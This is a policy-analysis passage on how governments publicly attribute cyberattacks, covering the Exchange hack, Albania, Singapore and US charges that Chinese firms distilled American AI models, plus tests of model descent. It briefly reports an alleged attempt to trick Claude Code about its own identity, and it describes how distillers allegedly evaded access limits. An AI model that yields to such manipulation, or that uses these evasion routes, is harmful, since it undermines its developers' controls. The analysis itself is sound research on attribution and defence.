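Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian made a similar point on 20 July (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2021*, 2021). He called the accusations groundless and said that the American technical details did not amount to "a complete chain of evidence". He added that the Europeans were relying on "hearsay evidence" from a country that had spied on their leaders. China would have denied the charge whatever the evidence, but the EU had published nothing that would answer the complaint about hearsay. Zhao also accused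 the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for 11 years.

Vaguer statements may have drawn less anger. Zhao did not mention the EU's declaration, and Soesanto found no reaction from Zhao's ministry to Japan's statement, which came from a press secretary rather than a minister. Norway stopped short of blaming the Chinese government but summoned its ambassador, and the Chinese embassy there demanded proof.

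The allies announced no sanctions over Exchange that day. A reporter asked why the United States had penalized Russia much more heavily for the SolarWinds hack, over which it had imposed sanctions in April. The official replied that the administration had focused first on persuading other countries to join it and was not ruling out further action. The United States did announce criminal charges on 19 July, and a casual reader could easily have connected them with Exchange, but they were for APT40's activities between 2011 and 2018.

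### The arrest in Milan

Almost four years later, on 3 July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, in Milan at the request of the United States. The US Justice Department announced nine charges against him and a second man, Zhang Yu, who remained at large (*Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*). Italy's highest court of appeal rejected a defence petition on 16 April 2026 (ANSA, *Italy extradites Chinese 'hacker' to the United States*), and Xu was in Texas by the end of that month. He pleaded not guilty and insists that the police detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). There appears to be no verdict yet.

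The charges are much more specific than anything the allies published in 2021. According to the US Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a Shanghai company, and officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau directed his hacking. On about 30 January 2021, he allegedly told Zhang that he had broken into a Texas university's network. About four weeks later, he allegedly reported his successes to one of the officers, who told him to get a list of other intrusions from a colleague.

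If prosecutors prove this, they will have evidence of state direction that was missing from the published case against Park. That evidence would also support the American and Canadian statements over Biden's remark that China was not doing the hacking itself. But it would cover only one contractor's part in a campaign that many groups joined, and the Justice Department says that such contractors hack for profit and sell to others what the Chinese government doesn't want. It is unclear when investigators obtained the messages, so the messages do not show how good the allies' evidence was in July 2021.

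### How allies could share a notice of stolen weights

The most cautious signatory controls the wording only when everyone has to sign the same text. The Five Eyes avoided this by publishing five texts, so Canada could blame the ministry even though Britain did not. But recipients had to compare the texts to find out what the allies agreed on.

Collective texts can also report one member's accusation. In May 2025, NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) recognised that the Czech government had attributed an attack on its foreign ministry to China, specifically APT31. The EU likewise wrote that "Czechia determined" that APT31 was responsible, in a statement reproduced in Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Cyber* (2025). Both texts linked the group to the MSS without claiming that every member had reached that conclusion. The EU has since gone further against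 Russia. In July 2026 it directly blamed the FSB's Centre 16, which shows that the need for unanimity does not always produce a vague text.

The specimen "require" clause would be hard to apply to a joint notice because it is unclear whose suspicion counts. If one EU government suspected a state and the other 26 had no opinion, the clause could force the EU to name the state based on one member's intelligence, or allow it to say truthfully that the EU as a whole suspected nobody. A clearer rule would put the duty on each government separately.

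Recruiting allies also takes time that the victims may not have. Each government wants to see the evidence before it signs, and each new reader increases the risk that the suspect will learn how the victim found out. A state could send a notice with only the facts of the theft within days, then invite allies to sign a later update that names the suspect.

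## Albania and Singapore: what it costs to name a state and to hold back

Most of the governments that accused China over the Microsoft Exchange hack were rich or powerful enough to absorb some retaliation, but small states have more to fear. Albania, which has fewer than three million people, accused Iran of a cyberattack in September 2022 and suffered another attack two days later. Singapore announced in July 2025 that a threat group was attacking its critical infrastructure, but refused to say which country the group worked for.

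The two cases differ in more than whether the government named a state. Albania's attackers wrecked computers, while Singapore's seem to have been mainly spying. Albania also had little to lose in its relations with Iran, whose ambassador it had expelled in 2018, whereas Singapore depends heavily on Chinese trade and investment.

### Albania accuses Iran

On 15 July 2022, hackers encrypted and wiped computers belonging to the Albanian government, which had recently moved most of its public services online. Prime Minister Edi Rama later said that every system was working again and that no data was permanently lost, but the White House said the attack had "destroyed government data". The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reprints both statements, and nothing in them explains the difference.

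The intruders had been in the network for 14 months. Albania called in Microsoft's investigators, who found that the intruders had probably entered in May 2021 through a document-sharing server that lacked a security update (Microsoft, 2022). They copied government email from October 2021 until May 2022. The theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the hackers had not then launched a destructive attack.

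The hackers objected to Albania sheltering about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group that Iran considers terrorist. In their ransom message, they asked why Albanians' taxes should pay for "terrorists of Durres", the county where the MEK has its camp. On 18 July, a group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility for the attack. Over the next month it leaked government documents, sometimes after letting its followers vote on what to release.

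Rama blamed Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack. He said Iran had sponsored the attack through four hacking groups, and he gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave the country. According to USIP, Albania was the first country to break off diplomatic relations over a cyberattack. Rama called his evidence "irrefutable" but shared it only with allies and other friendly governments.

The next day, Microsoft published a good deal of evidence of its own:

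- Its investigators had observed the attackers operating from Iran.
- The wiper contained the same licence key as ZeroCleare, a wiper that Iranian state hackers had used against a Middle Eastern energy company in 2019.
- The ransomware carried a digital certificate in the name of a Kuwaiti telecoms company. Microsoft had seen this certificate on only 15 other files, and some of the files that carried it had links to Iran.

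Microsoft also argued that a false flag was unlikely because the messages imitated earlier attacks on Iran so closely. For example, the ransom message listed phone numbers for senior Albanian politicians, just as hackers had once displayed a number for the office of Iran's Supreme Leader. Microsoft's argument is weak compared with the technical evidence, because the attacks on Iran were public and a forger could have studied them too.

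Microsoft had high confidence that the Iranian government sponsored the attack, but only moderate confidence that the hackers who broke in and stole the email were linked to a known group with ties to Iran's intelligence ministry. The US Treasury blamed the ministry on 9 September without giving a confidence level.

Not all of Albania's allies joined it in blaming Iran. The United States accused the Iranian government on the same day as Rama. NATO acknowledged the statements in which Albania and other allies blamed Iran but did not make the accusation itself, as in the Microsoft Exchange case. The EU expressed "full solidarity" without mentioning Iran.

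Crisis Group reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied the accusation, saying the country "rejects and condemns" the use of cyberspace to attack other countries' infrastructure. The ministry also criticised Albania for hosting a "terrorist cult".

### Whether the accusation caused the second attack

A great deal happened in the three days before the second attack:

| Date in September 2022 | Event |
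| --- | --- |
| Wednesday 7 | Albania accuses Iran and breaks off relations, and the United States backs the accusation |
| Thursday 8 | NATO and the EU condemn the July attack, and Microsoft publishes its evidence |
| Friday 9 | The United States imposes sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, and that evening hackers attack an Albanian police system |

The attack targeted the system that handles Albania's border records. The interior ministry said it came from the same source as the July attack, according to The New Arab's *Albania reports 2nd cyberattack by Iran, on border systems* (2022). By Sunday the system was running again, and Rama said the hackers had leaked nothing, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

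The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. If attacks of this size came at random about once every eight weeks, the chance of one starting within two days of the accusation would be only about 4 percent. The eight-week figure is a guess based on a single interval, but the timing would be suspicious even if attacks were much more frequent.

It is harder to say which event provoked the hackers. In an advisory reprinted by HSToday, the FBI and CISA judged that the September attacks were "likely" retaliation for both the public accusation and the break in relations. *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), mentions only the break. The American sanctions are another possible cause, but the hackers would have had to react to them within hours.

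Public blame alone seems not to have been enough to provoke another destructive attack. On 4 August, the American security company Mandiant had already published an analysis linking the July attack to Iran with moderate confidence. HomeLand Justice kept leaking documents, but no second destructive attack came to light in the next five weeks. However, Iran may care less about an accusation from a company than one from a government.

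The hackers also had a motive before anyone accused Iran. Microsoft thought Iran was retaliating for cyberattacks it blamed on Israel and the MEK, and the July attack came a week before a planned MEK summit. The quarrel over the MEK continued after September, so Albania could have expected more attacks even if it had said nothing. The FBI and CISA found that the hackers used similar methods and malware in both attacks, which suggests they did not have to prepare the second from scratch. The events of that week in September probably affected the timing of the second attack more than whether Albania would be attacked again.

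Attacks on Albania continued after it named Iran. HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility for an attack on the country's parliament in December 2023. Rama has since boasted that Tehran's attacks fail every day, according to Abc News' *Shqipëria e para në botë për sigurinë kibernetike*. In July 2026, an American report still listed Albania as exposed to Iranian and Russian threats, according to PortaliFiks' *SHBA ngre alarmin* (2026).

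It hasn't discouraged Albania from supporting other accusers either. In November 2026, its foreign minister, Ferit Hoxha, declared solidarity with France over cyberattacks allegedly carried out by a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards (*Hoxha për sulmet kibernetike në Francë*, 2026).

Breaking off relations also meant that Albania could no longer raise a new incident with an Iranian ambassador in Tirana. After a theft of weights, the victim might badly need such a channel to warn the thief's government that the model is dangerous to run without safeguards, or to ask it not to pass on the copy. A government can name a state without closing that state's embassy, so Albania lost the channel because of how it responded, not because of the accusation itself.

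### Singapore names a group but no country

On 18 July 2025, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, disclosed at a dinner for the country's Cyber Security Agency that the threat group UNC3886 was attacking critical infrastructure "right now" (*Opening Speech by Mr K Shanmugam, Coordinating Minister for National Security*, 2025). He did not say which companies or sectors it had attacked. Mandiant, which named the group, uses "UNC" for groups it has not yet matched to a known one, but it had already publicly linked UNC3886 to China.

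When reporters asked Shanmugam the next day why he had named the group, he said the government was confident who the attacker was and that "Singaporeans ought to know where the attack was coming from". He dismissed a question about Chinese retaliation as speculative. He declined to say whom the group was linked to, calling it "not something I want to go into" (*Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident by Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

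These answers don't fit together very well. A Singaporean who wanted to know where the attack was coming from would presumably have wanted to know the country. Shanmugam never said the government was unsure which country was responsible, so he left open whether the government lacked proof or was avoiding a quarrel.

Louise Marie Hurel called this approach "naming without (fully) naming" in *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. She thought that accusing China outright could have brought more hacking or quiet economic retaliation. She also found it revealing that Singapore named UNC3886, a group with no official link to a particular Chinese agency. Singapore had not publicly named Volt Typhoon, another group with links to China, which had reportedly breached the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel in 2024.

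Singapore had used even vaguer wording before. In the same speech, Shanmugam said that the hackers who stole the records of more than 1.5 million patients from SingHealth in 2018 were "likely linked to a foreign Government". Such wording gives other governments the useful information that they are dealing with a state, and no particular country has to reply. *As Cyber Threats Grow, Singapore Walks a Careful Line* (2025), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, also describes the country's approach as cautious.

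The Chinese embassy replied anyway, but to the press. In a Facebook post on 19 July, it called the reported link to China "groundless smears and accusations", according to Reuters' *China denies link to espionage group accused of attacking Singapore critical infrastructure*. Hurel noted that the embassy did not address Singapore's government directly. A few days later, a Straits Times columnist wrote that denials alone could not settle the matter. In a letter that The Straits Times published on 5 August as *China firmly against and cracks down on all forms of cyber attacks* (2025), the embassy complained that he had relied mainly on Mandiant and American officials.

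China was therefore still drawn into the story, but not naming it let the government stay out of the argument. No retaliation has come to light, but outsiders might never hear about a cancelled meeting or a private warning.

Singapore has since disclosed more about the attack, though still not the country. On 9 February 2026, nearly seven months after the first announcement, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said that UNC3886 had targeted all four of the country's major telecoms companies. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation Cyber Guardian*, added several details:

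- The group used at least one zero-day exploit, meaning an attack on a flaw for which no fix existed.
- It stole a small amount of technical data, probably to learn how the networks worked. Investigators had found no evidence that it took sensitive customer data.
- It reached a few critical systems in one case, but did not get far enough to disrupt services.
- More than 100 people from six government agencies worked on the response.

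Teo said the defenders had contained the attack for now, but that such groups do not give up just because someone has detected or identified them. Singapore therefore has no more reason than Albania to think an announcement drove its attackers away.

### What defenders lost without the country's name

Naming China would have added little for an engineer at a telecoms company in another country, who would have wanted to know what UNC3886 attacks, how it hides, and what traces it leaves. An annex to Shanmugam's speech covered the first two in general terms. It said the group exploits unknown flaws in equipment from Fortinet, VMware and Juniper, and works through the software that runs virtual machines, where ordinary security tools may miss it. The engineer could find the traces by looking up the name UNC3886, because Mandiant had published detailed reports on the group, including one in March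 2025 on its malware for Juniper routers.

Singapore's other omissions may have mattered more. The public did not learn until February that the targets were telecoms companies, and Teo did not name the product with the previously unknown flaw. Companies abroad that used the same product would not have known to check it unless its maker warned them privately. In his annex, Shanmugam justified the silence as necessary to protect a continuing operation, since intruders who learn what investigators have found can change their methods.

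Singapore could also tell some defenders more than it told the public. In October 2025, it announced that it would share classified threat intelligence with the owners of selected critical infrastructure (Tham, 2025, *Singapore government to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors*). Those companies may well have learned the country's name. A year later, the head of a government technology centre described growing exchanges of "weak signals", data that looks suspicious but may turn out to be harmless (Devaraj, 2026, *Sharing ‘weak signals’ early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics*).

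Naming the suspected country would help with some decisions. Shanmugam warned that attacks could force Singapore to reconsider its vendors and supply chains, and a company can hardly do that without knowing which country's suppliers to worry about. After a theft of weights, a cloud provider might also want to know which country's front companies could be renting chips to run the stolen model.

Naming a country may also get people to act faster. Egloff reports in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that the US National Security Agency found defenders respond more quickly to a warning about a flaw when the warning names the adversary exploiting it. This is the best evidence that Singapore's silence hurt defenders. But it is one agency's account of its own warnings, and it doesn't separate the effect of naming a country from that of naming a threat group. Managers may take a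 flaw more seriously because they hear that spies are using it, so a notice that said only "a state intelligence service" could produce much of the same urgency.

The label UNC3886 worked well in Singapore partly because Mandiant had followed the group for years. If an unknown group stole a model's weights, readers would find no earlier reports under its new label, so the notice itself would have to describe the intruders' methods. The sender also could not rely on a security company having already named the country.

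### Which aims the evidence supports

Governments have at least four reasons to name a state: to deter it, to build international norms, to warn defenders, and to justify penalties. Egloff, a researcher based in Switzerland, divides the purposes by time. In the short term, an accusation exposes an operation and forces the hackers to find out how they were caught and replace their tools. In the medium term, the accuser shows other states which behaviour it won't accept. In the long term, accusations may help form customary international law.

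Egloff and Max Smeets argued in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021) that more public attribution is not always better. They wrote that a government should have a consistent goal and weigh the possible harm case by case, taking into account the evidence, its allies, the law and the wider political situation. A rule requiring every notice to name a suspect would prevent this case-by-case judgement.

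**Deterrence.** Officials often say that public accusations deter hackers, but the independent evidence for this is weaker than their statements. At a panel that RUSI held with two British universities, Sean Newell of the US Justice Department said that his department had an established record of using criminal charges and other public tools to "disrupt and deter" state hacking, a policy he helps run.

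In her doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, Nguyen (2022) examined American charges against foreign hackers who were unlikely to stand trial. She concluded that such charges can deter hackers who want status, because being called criminals lowers their prestige, but tend not to deter those who want money. For example, a steep fall in Chinese hacking coincided with charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014, while North Korea's Lazarus group kept stealing. She also concluded that the July 2021 charges against members of APT40, which came on the same day as the allied statements about Microsoft Exchange, failed to deter.

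Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved the charges caused any decline. In the Chinese case, Xi Jinping was reorganising the armed forces at about the same time, and in 2015 he made his agreement with Obama on commercial spying. Criminal charges also do more than a notice would, because they name individuals, who may then have to avoid travelling for fear of arrest.

Better statistics would be hard to produce, even with many more cases. Suppose a group tries to break into a country's networks 40 times in a year and the country detects 20 of the attempts. The country publicly accuses the state behind the group and detects only 10 attempts the next year. The accusation may have halved the number of attempts, or the group may have made another 40 with new tools and the country detected only a quarter of them. Governments are also more likely to make accusations after an unusually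 bad year, and the next year would tend to be better even without an accusation. No study appears to have overcome these problems.

If Nguyen is right about motives, naming the suspected state may do little to deter theft of weights, because a state that steals a model to save hundreds of millions of dollars resembles her profit-seekers. But naming might deter a government that wanted to present the stolen model as a national achievement, since an accusation could discredit that claim.

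*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), published in the journal *International Studies Perspectives*, argues that repeated public accusations can gradually establish a shared practice of condemning certain attacks. It examines patterns of accusation from 2000 to 2023 in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents and uses Albania as its illustration. The Albanian case fits the argument, since the United States accused Iran of breaking a norm against damaging critical infrastructure and the EU condemned a breach of norms that all UN members had endorsed.

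This is good evidence that some governments are trying to build norms, but not that the accused states accept them. The study presents its patterns as exploratory and describes the accusations as a Western strategy. A theft of weights would be a harder test than Albania, because governments have not agreed on a clear rule against quietly copying data for intelligence purposes. Confidential notices would contribute little to a norm, since most states would never see them.

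**Warning.** The evidence for this aim is stronger, but it mainly supports publishing technical details. On 21 September 2022, two weeks after Albania accused Iran, American agencies published signs of the intrusion that other organisations could search for (CISA, *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania*, 2022). Mandiant had published its analysis of the malware seven weeks earlier, and neither publication depended on Rama naming Iran.

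A government has to name a state to sanction it for an attack. The United States announced sanctions two days after blaming Iran for the attack on Albania. They probably changed little, because Iran's intelligence ministry was already under American sanctions on three other grounds, including support for terrorism.

An accusation can also put a government under pressure to impose a penalty it would rather avoid. Once it has told the public that a foreign state attacked it, doing nothing looks weak. Rama described breaking off relations as "totally forced on us". He later told Politico that he had considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5, under which allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, but decided against it. Singapore's ministers did not have to explain why they were not punishing China, because they had never accused it.

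## Charges that Chinese developers copied AI models, 2025 and 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models, and said that the Chinese government likely knew. This position fell between Albania's and Singapore's. The agencies did not accuse the companies of taking any weights. Fourteen months earlier, anonymous analysts had accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, but Alibaba had already published those weights for anyone to download.

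Neither case concerned stolen secret weights, but they are the closest precedents for accusing a developer of copying an AI model. They also involved records of who got access to the model and tests of whether another model descends from it, both of which investigators would want after a theft of weights.

### What the agencies accused the companies of

The alleged copying was distillation. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers so that it responds in the same way. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design, but it picks up some of the original's abilities. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* explained that this takes less time and money than developing those abilities independently. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller ones that are cheaper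 to run.

In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying AI models. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (typically words or parts of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

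The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but they objected to its scale and to how the companies had allegedly got around the American developers' regional restrictions and terms of use. Some requests went through "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries that pass on requests from customers the developers would otherwise block. Others went through resellers whose systems hide information about the user. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers.

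Just Security reported that Microsoft's researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that the White House had accused Chinese companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier in the year. The Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) described the September advisory as more detailed than the earlier American accusations.

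### How far they accused the Chinese government

The agencies stated as fact that the six companies had distilled American models. They hedged only about whether the government knew, writing that the companies had done this "Likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies followed that scale, they saw at least a one in five chance that the government did not know.

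Even without the hedge, the charge would have been limited, because the agencies did not say in their summary that the Chinese government had ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. As with Park Jin Hyok's employer, a company's acts would not normally count as a government's own just because the government knew about them.

The agencies also left unclear what they believed the Chinese government knew. In the summary, they wrote that it was likely aware that the six companies were extracting data. In the section on attribution, they wrote that China's AI sector had turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", likely with the government's knowledge. An official could easily know that Chinese developers learn from foreign models without knowing that DeepSeek was using disguised accounts.

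These passages also did not specify when the government found out. By September, Beijing had known about the allegations for months, because American companies and the White House had made them in public. The charge matters only if officials knew before the allegations became public, or knew more than had been reported. A notice of stolen weights that accused a state of knowing about the theft would need to specify what the state knew and when it found out.

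### What evidence the agencies published

The advisory was unusually specific about the companies. Its entry on DeepSeek listed a dozen American models and the skills DeepSeek allegedly took from them, including legal work and creative writing. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

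However, the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not show how the agencies know any of this. They contain no account names, payment records or internal messages. Two reporters for a Chinese state newspaper, the Global Times, wrote that the advisory "provided no evidence" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is a fair complaint about those entries, but detailed claims do give the accused something specific to dispute.

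One detail of the agencies' charge looks wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind and got the dates wrong. The mistake doesn't make the wider charge false, but it is a reason not to take the rest of the list on trust. Outsiders could catch it only because the agencies named the models they said DeepSeek had copied.

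No ally signed the advisory, and none appears to have endorsed it since, although the Five Eyes had already worked together on AI. In June 2026, they had jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was only months away, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The agencies may not have asked their allies to join, or the allies may have had no evidence of their own, since the relevant account records belong to American companies. Getting allies to sign would also have taken time, as it did after the Microsoft Exchange hack.

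The agencies put no restrictions on who could read the advisory, so the accused companies could read it too. It recommended, among other things, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This advice was useful to American developers, but it also gave the accused companies a reason to check the data they had collected. A notice of stolen weights sent to every state would have the same problem if it described how the victim planned to find the copy.

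### China's replies and the talks that followed

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, replied the next day that Chinese AI came from greater self-reliance and asked the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). She also called for more cooperation between the two countries.

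The commerce ministry gave a longer answer the same day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, but spent much of its statement defending distillation as a normal practice. It accused the United States of double standards because some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models.

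Neither ministry said plainly whether the six companies had distilled American models. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry addressed none of the charges against particular companies, nor the bulk purchase of subscriptions. The ministry could have started by responding to the dates in the DeepSeek entry. A government that doesn't answer such details may be hiding something or may not want to discuss its companies' business on the accuser's terms.

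The agencies got little credit for hedging about the government's role. Mao treated the advisory as a smear on China, and a Chinese academic told the Global Times that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the government and the military.

The commerce ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies over distillation. It seems to have meant "countermeasures" in the everyday sense of retaliation, which could include lawful trade restrictions. The ministry tied the threat to penalties, so the accusation alone would not have triggered it. A government that names a suspect might therefore face most of the consequences only when it acts on the accusation.

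When the agencies published the advisory, Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI within weeks. The Chinese foreign ministry did not call the talks off, and on 10 September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two governments were discussing meetings between their leaders "within the year" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 10, 2026*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents, and their governments planned further AI talks for November.

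This is useful evidence that an accusation need not shut down communication between rivals. But it is only one case, and communication was fairly easy to maintain because the United States had mainly blamed companies and both presidents had other reasons to meet. The agreement also did not settle the dispute. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

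### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Qwen in a paper posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The paper carries six names, which may not be real. One unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

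Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made it by upcycling Qwen, which means copying the weights of that smaller, ordinary model into the larger one and then training it further. HonestAGI accused Huawei of hiding the model's origin and falsely claiming to have trained it from scratch. Using Qwen would not have been theft, because its licence allows others to build on the model if they keep the copyright notices.

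HonestAGI's main evidence was a fingerprint, a set of measurements that should be similar in two models only if they are related. It worked as follows:

1. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Qwen 2.5 14B. Each layer has four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, which help determine what the model takes from earlier words. The analysts extracted these tables from both models.
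2. They calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. For Qwen, this gave a sequence of 48 spreads for Q, another 48 for K, and so on.
3. They rescaled each sequence to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that only the pattern of rises and falls from layer to layer counted. Where two models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter sequence to fit.
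4. They calculated the correlation between the two models' sequences for each type of table.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the rescaled spreads of one model, b₁, b₂ and so on are those of the other, and L is the number of layers, the correlation is

ρ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_L b_L) / L

A correlation of 1 means the spreads rise and fall in exactly the same pattern, and one near 0 means they have almost no linear relationship. A three-layer model with spreads of 2, 3 and 7 would correlate perfectly with one with spreads of 20, 30 and 70. A copier therefore couldn't defeat the test by multiplying all the weights by the same number.

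Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known history, including an earlier Qwen mixture of experts that Alibaba had openly made by upcycling. It still resembled the model it came from.

### Whether the match was convincing

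Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI had also found a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it had used some open-source code and labelled it properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is weak evidence of copied weights, because a developer can reuse another company's software to run a model it trained itself.

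The fingerprint is more troubling for Huawei, but its main weakness is that a high correlation can have causes other than copying. Yoon and colleagues themselves thought that the patterns reflected a model's design as well as its training. If Huawei had borrowed Qwen's design and trained new weights, the two models might have looked more alike than most unrelated pairs.

Twelve models are also too few to show how often this happens. Correlations between Qwen models, which share a developer, ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest was close to Pangu's average of 0.927. Members of the Pangu team replied on GitHub that the same test gave scores above 0.8 to Qwen and Baichuan 2, a model from another Chinese company. The 48 spreads are less informative than their number suggests, because neighbouring layers tend to be similar. Any two models whose spreads rise steadily from the first layer to the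 last will correlate well.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later compared the method with other tests on models of known origin. The method gave high scores to models built on the same base, which is the relationship HonestAGI alleged. But its scores for different-sized models from one series overlapped with those for models from unrelated developers, so a middling score is weak evidence of where a model came from.

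*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reported that HonestAGI's method classified 99.6 percent of model pairs correctly on a standard benchmark. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2 percent of the related ones. A match is weaker evidence when a developer checks many models. If a developer compared its stolen model with 1,000 others, one of which was a copy, it would expect about ten false alarms along with the true match. The benchmark has no upcycled models, so its results may not apply to a case like Pangu.

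The match justified an investigation but did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub, perhaps because it had lost confidence in it or merely wanted to avoid trouble. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

Huawei could have supported its denial by letting a trusted outsider privately examine the model's checkpoints, which are copies that developers often save at different stages of training. The early checkpoints of a model trained from scratch should have weights that are still close to random, while those of a model made from Qwen would resemble Qwen from the start. A government accused of running a stolen model could offer the same kind of evidence, although a secret laboratory would be unlikely to let an outsider in.

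### A better test of descent

Zhang and Goldstein's own method estimates how likely a match is to arise by chance. It starts from the table in which a model stores a list of numbers for each token. Developers normally fill this table with random numbers before training, so two models that start separately end up with unrelated coordinate systems for the same tokens. A model built from another's weights starts with that model's coordinate system and largely keeps it during further training.

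The method finds the rotation that best lines up the two models' tables. It then measures how close this rotation is to a simple reordering of the coordinates, which gives a score c. If each token has n coordinates, the probability that unrelated models would reach that score is roughly

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! is the number of possible orders. For related models, c grows in proportion to n, so the probability quickly becomes tiny.

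In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the table of a small Qwen model with 896 coordinates and retrained the model with a different way of splitting text into tokens. After 12 billion tokens of training, the score was 325.9, which has a probability of about 10^(−20,806) of arising by chance. The experiment is relevant to cases like Pangu, which also splits text differently from Qwen. But the method failed to find a significant match early in the retraining, and the researchers acknowledge that some ways of transforming the weights might escape it.

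A suspect whose model closely resembles the victim's might admit to distillation but deny stealing the weights. Another experiment by Zhang and Goldstein would help assess that denial. They trained models on the same data from different random starting points and found no significant match between the models' weights. A distilled model normally has its own starting point too, so it should not match the victim's weights as a stolen copy would. The result would be harder to interpret if the suspect had started from an open model that the victim had also used.

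### Tests that only need the model's answers

Investigators need the suspect's weights to compare them with the victim's. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls such comparisons white-box tests and contrasts them with black-box tests, in which an auditor only sends questions to a model and studies the answers. A victim could use a black-box test if the thief sold access to the stolen model online.

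People have identified a copied model by an unusual ability at least once. In 2024, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders found that it was based on a Chinese model, MiniCPM, without giving credit. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the clue was that Llama3-V could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that MiniCPM had learned during training. Few developers would have taught a model to do that independently.

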